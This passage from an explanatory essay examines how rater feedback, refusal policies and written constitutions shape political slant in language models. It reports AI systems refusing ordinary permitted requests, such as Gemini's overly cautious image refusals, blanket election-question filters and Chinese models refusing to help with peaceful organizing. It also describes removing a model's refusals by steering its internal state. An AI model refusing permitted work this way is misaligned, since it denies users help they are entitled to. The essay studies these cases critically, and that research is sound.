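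In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the best direct comparison of ways to handle disagreement among raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers on gender-related subjects, and then trained seven models to be less toxic. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for training only on answers that all raters agreed on.

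Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping disagreement worked 53% better than majority voting. Part of that advantage may come from more training examples, because each answer had about three ratings. Averaging the ratings is a fairer comparison with majority voting, since both leave one judgement per answer, and averaging still reduced toxicity by 0.229. Majority voting therefore seems to discard useful information, at least about toxicity.

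### The early evidence that feedback moved models left

The claim that raters made chatbots liberal draws on two studies of models that are now several generations old. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had an AI write statements that people with a particular outlook would accept, and asked people to check a sample. They then tested whether Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters agreed with the statements. Models with more RLHF agreed more often with both liberal and conservative statements, but the liberal increase was larger, so the net shift was to the left.

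The increase on both sides suggests that RLHF had partly made the models more inclined to agree in general. Raters could also have produced the net shift without rewarding liberal opinions. If they consistently rewarded kind and helpful answers, a model might learn to answer every question, including political ones, as it expects a kind and helpful person would. Nobody has shown that this happened, but even conservative raters could produce a left-leaning model this way.

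*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each question, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the options with each group's answers. The base models were most like moderates and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were most like liberals and well-educated people with high incomes. The table shows the similarity scores (1 is a perfect match) for one of OpenAI's base models and the newest of its feedback-trained models in the study.

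| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The feedback-trained model matched every group less well than the base model did, probably because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while the members of any group disagree with one another. It ended up closest to liberals because its match with them fell least. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with each group's most common answers, it looked much more like liberals and moderates. The formula for pooled preferences would lead us to expect a model that gives a group's most popular answer nearly every time, but other parts of the training could have had the same effect.

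Feedback didn't move every model this way. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in newer models from the Qwen, Falcon and Llama families. On questions from a large US election survey, the three base models were near the political centre and mixed liberal and conservative positions at least as much as the median voter. Their finished versions were close to strong Democrats and about as consistent in their positions as strong partisans.

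Before-and-after comparisons like these can't isolate the raters' influence. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that base models' incoherent answers can make an existing lean look smaller than it is, so the comparisons may also exaggerate the change.

### A left lean without political raters

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model would lean left even if nobody had rated political opinions. The paper first measured the slant of three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, written by GPT-3.5. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher rewards on average.

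The researchers then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The training data included science questions, facts from Wikipedia and simple facts about the world. About 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others had political content, and the researchers removed the political content they found. They trained a model for each combination of four datasets and three base model sizes, and 11 of the 12 still favoured the left-leaning statements. Larger models usually leaned further left.

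The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but both kinds of reward model preferred right-leaning statements on taxes. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned stylistic cues, such as the word "not" being linked to both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model given only short sequences of words reproduced the lean on one dataset but not on the other three, so style probably explains little of it.

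This result considerably weakens the case that raters' political opinions caused the left lean, because those opinions can't have entered through data about scientific facts. But it doesn't identify the cause. The base models may already have associated left-leaning statements with truth, or GPT-3.5 may have written more accurate or more persuasive statements for the left. Researchers could train the same models with the true and false labels shuffled. If the models still leaned left, learning to prefer the truth could not be the reason.

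*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that base models pass on their values. It compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and trained on identical preference data with identical settings. Their priorities still differed. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love".

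More preference data narrowed the difference between these two models, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. But the same amount didn't close the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen. The experiment by Christian and colleagues shows that two companies could use the same raters' judgements and still get reward models with different values. It didn't measure political slant, because a preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't a position on the left or right.

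### Changing only the raters

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, came closest to changing only the raters' party politics. They trained pairs of identical models on the same 500 survey questions and the same possible answers. One model in each pair learned from simulated raters who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other learned from simulated raters with those proportions reversed.

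The researchers then asked both versions of each model 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two versions gave different answers to 41% of the questions for a small Qwen model, 21% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B and 12% for Mistral 7B. In all five runs for each model, the version with mostly Democratic raters gave more Democratic answers on average. Qwen's answers still differed in the expected direction on subjects that the researchers had left out of its training. Raters' judgements about the economy, for instance, could affect its answers about immigration.

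Political comparisons are rare in ordinary preference data. Ceron and colleagues classified about 2.3% of the documents in OLMo 3's preference data as politically engaged.

β alone doesn't reliably predict how far raters will move a model. The experiment used β = 0.1. By the rule above, a 90% majority would eventually produce odds of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to one. Yet the paired models agreed on most of the new questions, partly because the questions were new and Democrats and Republicans sometimes share a favourite answer. The amount of training also mattered. With a lower learning rate and half as many passes through the data, the pairs differed on only 3% to 4% of the questions.

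The simulated raters were also more extreme than real ones. Every simulated Republican preferred whichever available answer was most popular among Republicans in the survey, so a view held by 55% of real Republicans became unanimous among the simulated ones. Törnberg and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test. It shows that a partisan pool of raters can shift a model, but it doesn't measure how much real raters have done so.

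They also tested pooling on an even smaller Qwen model. When each model in a pair learned only from its own partisan pool, the two differed on 31.9% of questions. When both learned from the whole population, they differed on only 3.8%, but both were then learning from the same national majority.

The alternative is to keep the groups' judgements separate within one model by telling it who the user is. After this kind of training, Mistral gave self-described Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of the questions, while Qwen did so for only 3–4%. This preserves disagreement between the parties, but it also means telling people what their own side tends to think. Each model was trained only once, so the difference between Mistral and Qwen may not be reliable.

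Ali and colleagues used real raters, so their evidence is more realistic, but it is less directly about politics. Conservatives gave the same answers higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did. Models trained on liberals' ratings then scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, perhaps because the liberals had rated more strictly. There was no similar gap in toxicity. These results don't show whether the models' views on tax or abortion changed.

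*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) trained separate classifiers on the labels that Republicans, Democrats and independents gave to comments about LGBTQ+ news. The classifiers reproduced some of the raters' political differences but agreed with one another more than the raters had. A classifier that sorts comments differs from a chatbot trained to earn rewards, so this result doesn't contradict the formula, but it is another reason not to assume that every model exaggerates its raters' views.

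### Did companies choose raters for their politics?

The most specific information in these studies about OpenAI's raters concerns InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Santurkar and colleagues, OpenAI described these raters as mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. These traits roughly match the groups that OpenAI's models resembled. But Santurkar and colleagues warn against drawing a conclusion about OpenAI's commercial systems, because the raters and data behind those were not public.

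The description also doesn't explain why OpenAI picked these people. American party labels may not suit a rater in Southeast Asia, who might have no view on most questions in a Pew survey.

A pool can be lopsided by chance. Suppose a company picked 227 raters at random, the number in the dataset that *RE-PO* used, from a public that was evenly split on a question. About a third of the time, the pool would divide 121 to 106 or more unevenly. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, a split of 121 to 106 would produce a model that gives the pool's majority answer 79% of the time. But the direction would differ from question to question, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a consistent lean across dozens of topics.

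Users can also act as raters, and they choose which model they use. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. If each company trained its model on its own users' feedback, the models could drift apart politically without any company planning it. In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, the models drifted apart when users cared enough about political fit and models learned quickly enough from feedback. Randomly reassigning the feedback among the models largely prevented the drift. Companies disclose little about how they use such feedback, so the drift remains a possibility.

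The instructions companies give their raters may matter more than whom they hire. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes several roles for raters, one of which is to extend the designers' own judgements to far more answers than the designers could check themselves. If raters do that job well, replacing liberals with conservatives should change little, and any slant is more likely to come from the instructions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* suggests that raters may also choose the answers they think their employer expects, even when nobody has told them to.

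The amplification of majorities is an emergent effect, because the mathematics is the same whether raters compare tax policies or recipes, and developers have a non-political reason for using the penalty. Claims about how much it has contributed to a particular commercial model's slant are still only allegations, since outsiders don't know how the model's raters divided, how strong the penalty was or when training stopped.

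The claim that companies chose raters for their politics is also only an allegation. The studies of OpenAI's workers describe who they were, and the experiments with partisan pools test what such a pool could do, but neither is evidence of why a company hired anyone. xAI's instruction about "woke ideology" concerns what its raters were to look for, so it isn't evidence of how the company selected them. Proof that a company asked applicants how they voted would be more relevant but not conclusive, because a company trying to balance its raters would have to ask the same question.

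## Case two: refusal policies

A refusal policy determines whether a model answers a political question at all, whereas preference training affects how it answers. One of the first complaints about ChatGPT was that it refused requests unequally, declining to write a poem praising Donald Trump and then writing one praising Joe Biden. Refusals are easier to count than slanted arguments, but they are harder to interpret as evidence about a model, because a company can block a question before the model answers it.

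### Where a refusal comes from

A developer can train a model to refuse certain kinds of requests by showing it examples of such requests paired with polite refusals, or by rewarding refusals during preference training. This behavior is then part of the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too.

A system prompt can have the same effect without any training. If a developer adds the line "Do not discuss elections", the model will usually decline to discuss them until the developer deletes the line.

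The developer can also put a separate filter around the model. The filter checks the user's message or the model's draft answer and can substitute a stock reply. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call this "active moderation". They found code in the web page for Microsoft's chatbot Copilot suggesting that the company had added such a filter in May 2024. People who asked Copilot about elections got the reply "Looks like I can't respond to this topic".

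| Source of the refusal | Who can remove it | Does a downloaded model include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The developer, or anyone able to modify an open model | Yes |
| System prompt | The developer, by editing the text | No |
| Separate filter | The developer, by switching it off | No |

Researchers can often tell these apart by asking the same question through a model's developer interface and on its website. Before three German state elections in 2024, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, put election questions to Google's Gemini through the developer interface. Gemini answered, with 45% to 60% of its answers inaccurate. The browser version blocked such questions very effectively. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also found more refusals on Gemini's website and attributes them to its safety filters.

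The claim that "Gemini won't discuss elections" was therefore true of the website but not of the underlying model. A filter on a company's website matters to the people who use the site, but it is not a value in the model, and the company can remove it without retraining anything.

### Testing with matched requests

Some models are cautious about everything, so a high refusal rate is not evidence of a political slant. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models with requests that would shift power, and their average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. It compared each model's rate with its rate on control requests to separate general caution from caution about power.

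Paired prompts can show whether a model refuses one political side more often. *Clash of Languages* (2026) used an AI judge to grade 12,318 such pairs by whether the model helped one side more or treated both alike, counting refusal of both as equal treatment.

Small tests of this kind are weak evidence. Suppose a model refuses 12 of 100 requests from one side and 4 of 100 from the other. The gap is 8 percentage points, and its standard error is

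√(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.04 × 0.96/100) ≈ 0.038.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 15.4 points, and the true gap could be trivial or very large. Fisher's exact test, which is more suitable for small counts, gives *p* ≈ 0.065, which isn't significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. With 400 requests from each side and the same refusal rates, the interval would narrow to between 4.3 and 11.7 points.

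This calculation ignores the pairing. A pair in which the model refuses both requests shows no unequal treatment, so only pairs with a single refusal should count. If the model refused both requests in four pairs, there are eight pairs with a single refusal, and in all eight it refused the same side. Chance would produce a split that uneven only 0.8% of the time. If it never refused both requests in a pair, there are 16 pairs with a single refusal, and they split 12 to 4. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 7.7% of the time. The refusal totals are the same in both cases, so researchers should publish the result for each pair.

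The two requests also need to match in wording, because a single word can trigger a refusal. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 harmless sentence templates that mentioned different groups of people. The model refused none of them in Swahili but 169 in English, and 61.5% of the English refusals concerned race or ethnicity. This is probably because its safety training took place mostly in English and taught it to react to certain phrases, which can happen without anyone intending unequal treatment.

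### Chinese rules and Chinese models

The Chinese government's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, have an explicit political purpose. Article 4, quoted in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

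*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, contains the current test figures. It has been in force since 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power.

| Test | Smallest permitted question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
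| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Safety of its answers in general | 2,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |

The two refusal rates come from an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% figure is one of the main requirements. The questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. So a developer can't pass by making a model refuse everything about China, because the model has to give acceptable answers to many of these questions.

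The 90% requirement applies to what the model writes before any further processing, so a website filter can't satisfy it. The standard suggests additional training on safety data as one way to comply. This gives developers a reason to put restrictions into the model itself. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft the standard, so they almost certainly knew about the requirement. But Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

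Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

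Differences in training data could explain part of this, because Chinese censors removed much of the relevant text from the web long before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Pan and Xu found two reasons to doubt that training data explains everything. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, and switching a model from Chinese to English changed its refusal rate less than the country of origin did. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules, although its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that the rules caused the refusals.

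A later comparison shows how much such results depend on the choice of models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese models with four American ones on political and non-political requests of similar severity. The extra gap on political requests was 18.4 percentage points. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 24% of them produce a gap at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the gap to −0.9 points.

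Their better evidence comes from changing the request instead of the model. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the city names and the word for the government. One version might mention Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third the invented towns of Kingsport and Fairhaven. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the Chinese version but treated the foreign and invented versions about equally, so they weren't just reacting to place names.

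The models' refusals depended more on whether the user wanted to organize other people than on whether the user supported the government. They refused requests to mobilize people more often, even when the aim was a peaceful show of support for the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could mobilize people. Caution alone would probably not produce the same pattern in a model. However, the foreign country in the experiment was always a democracy, so the models might also refuse to help organize people in Iran or Cuba. Repeating the experiment with requests set in Tehran would test this.

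More recent DeepSeek models show a large gap too. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of requests involving the kind of claims critical of China that mainstream Western media have reported. The larger V4 Pro's compliance rate dropped by 55 percentage points. The drop was less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models tested, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the requests critical of China (83%) than with the benign ones (70%).

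Other studies report far fewer refusals by DeepSeek. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from Wikipedia and recorded refusal rates of 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, with refusals concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) submitted 646 politically sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply for only 12. But it found that DeepSeek often left out critical material or replaced it with the government's framing, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the censorship.

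### Restrictions inside open models

The audit of 646 topics cites earlier work that found much more censorship in small downloadable models, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's output. Liu and colleagues also found a difference in how the open models they tested handled requests about China and about other places. These restrictions don't depend on a website filter.

The reasoning DeepSeek R1 writes before it answers is further evidence that its position on Taiwan doesn't come only from a filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. All six Chinese models failed the test, and R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English. In its reasoning, R1 wrote that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". A filter can block an answer, but it wouldn't put that sentence into the model's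 reasoning. Ten questions are too few to rank the models, and the scores depend on a judgment about which answers are correct.

People who download a model can remove at least some refusals. *Refusal Steering* (2025) adjusted the internal state of a large Qwen model while it was running. The model had originally refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system, but after the adjustment it gave a balanced answer, without propaganda for or against the government. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge and had learned not to use it.

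A change that only stops refusals might leave the slant in place, since DeepSeek's answers on sensitive topics were often slanted even when it didn't refuse. One or two balanced examples from Qwen are too few to settle this. Researchers should give the modified model the matched questions again and grade its answers.

Retraining may have different results from this kind of adjustment. Pan and Xu included an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2, but we can learn little from it about removing political restrictions, because it refused 2.8% of the questions in Chinese and the other American models refused even fewer.

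The law is good evidence that the Chinese government intended political restrictions, and the experiment with city names is good evidence that models have them. It is plausible but unproven that the law caused the restrictions, because nobody has compared otherwise identical models trained with and without the rules. The restrictions are also not clearly locked in. Chinese developers keep them partly because the government still requires them. A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model inherits the restrictions but is not required to keep them, and it may be able to remove the refusals fairly cheaply.

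### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of a Black, apparently female pope and a Black Nazi officer, as Stanusch and colleagues recount. Some users accused it of bias against white people. Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, admitted that the company had tuned the feature to show diversity, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see a range of people. He said the feature went wrong because the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range of people made no sense, and because the model became "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests. He also said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images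 of any particular group.

A company would probably give Raghavan's explanation whether or not it was true. The historical pictures support it, though, because it is hard to think of a political goal that a picture of a Black Nazi officer would serve. The refusals are harder to judge. A paired test would have helped. Using Raghavan's own examples, a tester could ask many times for "a Black teacher in a classroom", then for a white teacher, and count the refusals. Without such counts, the claim that Gemini refused requests for one group more often rests on users' examples.

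Google therefore intended the feature to show a range of people, but the false history was probably emergent. The feature combined the Gemini app with a separate image model, Imagen 2. Raghavan said Google had "tuned" the feature but didn't say which part, so it is also unclear which layer was responsible.

The behaviour did not last long enough to look locked in. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised structural changes and better testing before launches, according to Michigan Public (2024). By August, Gemini was using a newer image model, Imagen 3.

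### Election questions

Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict Gemini's answers about elections. When it began doing so in the United States and India, it said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" (Field, *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*). In August 2024, Google extended the restrictions to several other AI products and explained that the technology "can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks".

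There was evidence of such mistakes. AI Forensics' *Chatbots* reports that Copilot made factual errors in 30% of its answers to simple election questions. It also says that Microsoft and Google introduced their filters after AI Forensics' investigations and a request for information from the European Commission. But the Commission first made such a request in March 2024, three months after Google announced its policy, so the request can't have been Google's original reason. It may have influenced Microsoft, whose filter appeared in May.

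Stanusch and colleagues tested the filters during the 2024 European and American election campaigns. Gemini blocked 98% of election questions, while ChatGPT blocked few. Copilot's rate depended heavily on the language of the question. It blocked 96% of English-language questions about the US election but only 20% of those in German. For the European election, it blocked 93% of questions in English and 23% in Greek.

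In Dutch, Copilot blocked 45% of questions about the US election and 25% of matching questions about the European one. There were only 20 questions about each election, so the 95% interval for this 20-point gap runs from roughly −9 to 49 points. The audit compared languages and elections, not parties, so it is not evidence that either filter favoured one side.

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, treated the two presidential candidates differently. In September 2024, a user asked it why she should vote for Donald Trump, and it said it couldn't promote a candidate. Asked the same about Kamala Harris, it praised her "proven track record". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Graham*, Trump's campaign called this election interference, and Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon about its "clear bias".

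Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* cites a person familiar with Amazon's briefing to congressional staff. According to that person, Amazon had manually blocked Alexa from answering requests for reasons to vote for Trump or Biden, but hadn't added Harris after she entered the race because few people asked about her. Over 43 days, users had requested reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times. The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) describes internal documents that linked the answers about Harris to a language model Amazon had added to make Alexa more accurate.

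The account of the blocks rests on one unnamed source, but it fits the facts. A company trying to help Democrats would have had little reason to block questions about Biden while he was the party's candidate. The unequal effect was real, but it probably emerged without anyone intending it. Amazon also blocked the Harris question within two hours of the video appearing.

A similar argument arose a week before the 2026 midterms. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, named Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 elections but referred people who asked about 2020 to the official results. Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*, quotes a critic who called the refusal a "political intervention". Google blamed a "technical gap" and said AI Mode checks answers about recent elections against news reports or Associated Press data,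 and answers about older ones against historical records. The check had failed for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races.

Katz (2026) reported in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that the Gemini app still named Biden, which suggests the cause was specific to AI Mode rather than a belief shared by all of Google's models. Molloy (2026) reported in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that the night before Google explained itself, AI Mode had also refused to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for re-election. This supports Google's explanation, because the technical gap might produce that refusal, while a plan to please Trump wouldn't obviously do so. Molloy also notes that people connecting from other countries got straight answers about 2020, which Google did not explain. AI Mode was naming Biden again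 by that evening, so the refusal didn't persist, but outsiders still can't verify its cause.

Election refusals in general have not lasted either. Three months after their first tests, Stanusch and colleagues found that Copilot's blocking rate in English had fallen from 90% to 30%. By September 2026, Google was offering polling locations, deadlines and live results in AI Mode and the Gemini app (Richardson, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, 2026). OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes similar information in ChatGPT, and Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic shows banners linking to voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works.

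### When refusing protects people

The best defence of these policies is that a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Someone who gets the wrong registration deadline may lose the chance to vote. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* recommended that chatbots give no information about the electoral process. In its tests on German elections, the best of the chatbots that answered gave 2 false or misleading responses out of 30.

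The 2026 policy change had drawbacks. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Refusing also has drawbacks, since some people who get no answer may not look elsewhere.

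If a refusal is meant to protect people, the developer should apply it equally to matched requests. Amazon said it blocked questions about Trump because Alexa shouldn't promote a candidate, but that reason applied equally to Harris. If Microsoft wanted to protect voters from errors, German speakers needed the filter as much as English speakers did. These inconsistencies show that the stated reasons don't fully explain which requests were answered, though they don't prove a political motive.

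The Chinese models' refusals could also be meant to protect the user, because organizing a petition may be riskier in Beijing than in Atlanta. But a model could warn the user about that risk and still help. A model that refuses for this reason should also refuse requests set in other repressive countries, which the version set in Tehran would test.

A refusal policy can treat two candidates equally and still favor one side. During the 2020 episode, AI Mode refused to say whether Biden had won or whether Trump had, so it would have passed a test that swapped only the names. But the refusal was more useful to people who deny that Biden won, because it treated a settled result as uncertain. Changing the year exposed the problem, since AI Mode answered the same question about 2016 and 2024.

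## Case three: constitutions and other written instructions

A refusal policy applies to certain requests, but developers intend a constitution to guide a model in every conversation. A political passage in a constitution is good evidence of what its authors wanted, but to show that it affected the model, someone has to check how it was used in training and test the trained model. Companies often publish these documents, so critics can quote such a passage, and readers can mistake it for proof that the company built its politics into the model.

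### How a text gets into a model

Researchers at Anthropic introduced constitutional training in 2022. They started with a model that already followed instructions and gave it requests that might draw a harmful answer, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi network. After the model answered, they showed it a principle and told it to criticize and then rewrite its answer. They repeated this with other principles and trained the model on the rewritten answers.

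Next, the model wrote two answers to each request, and an AI judge chose between them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the principles usually take the form "Choose the response that is more X". The judge's choices were used to train a reward model, and the rest of the process was the same as RLHF. People still rated answers for helpfulness, but the AI judge made most of the decisions about what was harmless.

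Political values can come from the model that judges responses as well as from the constitution's text. If the principle is "Choose the response that is most fair", the judge model applies a standard of fairness it learned from its own training data. Finding nothing partisan in a constitution therefore doesn't rule out that the model applies it in a partisan way.

Repeating an idea in the text can also give it more influence over training. If training draws one of 60 principles at random for each comparison, an idea that appears in six of them guides a tenth of the comparisons, while an idea that appears in one guides fewer than 2%. The word "harmless" appears six times in the constitution Anthropic used in 2023.

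Anthropic's current constitution is about 20,000 words long, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), a podcast with the Anthropic philosopher who led the writing. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) contrasts its reliance on judgement in particular situations with the earlier version's explicit principles.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution. An AI writes many documents that discuss the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave as it recommends. A base model learns from these the same way it learned from web pages, and then trains on conversations. To produce one set of conversations, Claude takes a section of the constitution, invents a user with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work, and drafts a reply. It then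 rewrites the reply to fit that section as closely as possible. The last stage is reinforcement learning.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Both Anthropic and OpenAI, whose equivalent document is called the Model Spec, openly take positions on political subjects.

| Subject | Anthropic, for Claude | OpenAI, for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Political balance | Treat opposing views equally well and don't volunteer political opinions | Be objective unless the user asks for something else |
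| Contested questions | Give several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus | Present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion |
| Human oversight | Put people's ability to oversee and correct AI ahead of the model's other values | Follow instructions in a set order of authority |

Anthropic defines political even-handedness as treating opposing views with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". In its January 2026 constitution, the company compares the reticence it wants from Claude to that of most professionals who deal with the public. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for example to provide one-sided arguments for debate practice.

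OpenAI gives users more explicit control. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post by thezvi about an earlier version of the spec, lists as "user-level" the rules on objectivity and on presenting any point of view, so users can override them. A ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views was not user-level. In October 2025, OpenAI summarized its policy as objectivity by default "with the user in control".

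The companies differ more over authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity, which the preamble discusses, is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The model should instead follow the chain of command, which runs from OpenAI through developers to users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI justifies this by appealing to human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own but not to act on them by undermining human oversight. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

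These positions are political in the sense that they concern who holds authority over a model, and both texts state them explicitly. Someone who thinks a machine should obey only its user has a real disagreement with both companies. However, neither text sides with a political party on tax, abortion or immigration.

Critics have to infer any partisan purpose. Anthropic published its even-handedness test in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported it in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing is consistent with an attempt to please the government, since the administration's executive order was less than four months old, but a company that just wanted customers in both parties might have published the same test. Even if political pressure explains the publication, it doesn't show that Anthropic moved Claude to the right.

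Another criticism is that written instructions can't be neutral. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec to let ChatGPT discuss more controversial subjects, TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called the company "either naive or disingenuous" for implying that important context could be separated from controversy. The objection is fair, but it applies to any text on the subject, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's text favours one side. To show that, a critic would need to find context that the model includes when answering conservatives' questions but omits when answering liberals', or the reverse.

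### A constitution written by the public

Huang and colleagues ran the best test so far of whether a constitution's wording affects a model's politics. In 2023 they asked 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 proposals, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense and those they considered irrelevant.

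To choose among these, they used software to group participants who voted alike. It found two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed. If 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 72% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The statements chosen for the constitution scored at least 0.723.

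The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and access for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models with the same training data, settings and random seed, changing only the constitution.

On a standard test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories, including disability. These results aren't independent, because all nine scores come from a single pair of models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than nine matching results from independent coin tosses, which would happen only about 0.4% of the time. Chance may explain part of the gap even with the same random seed, since small differences in training can grow.

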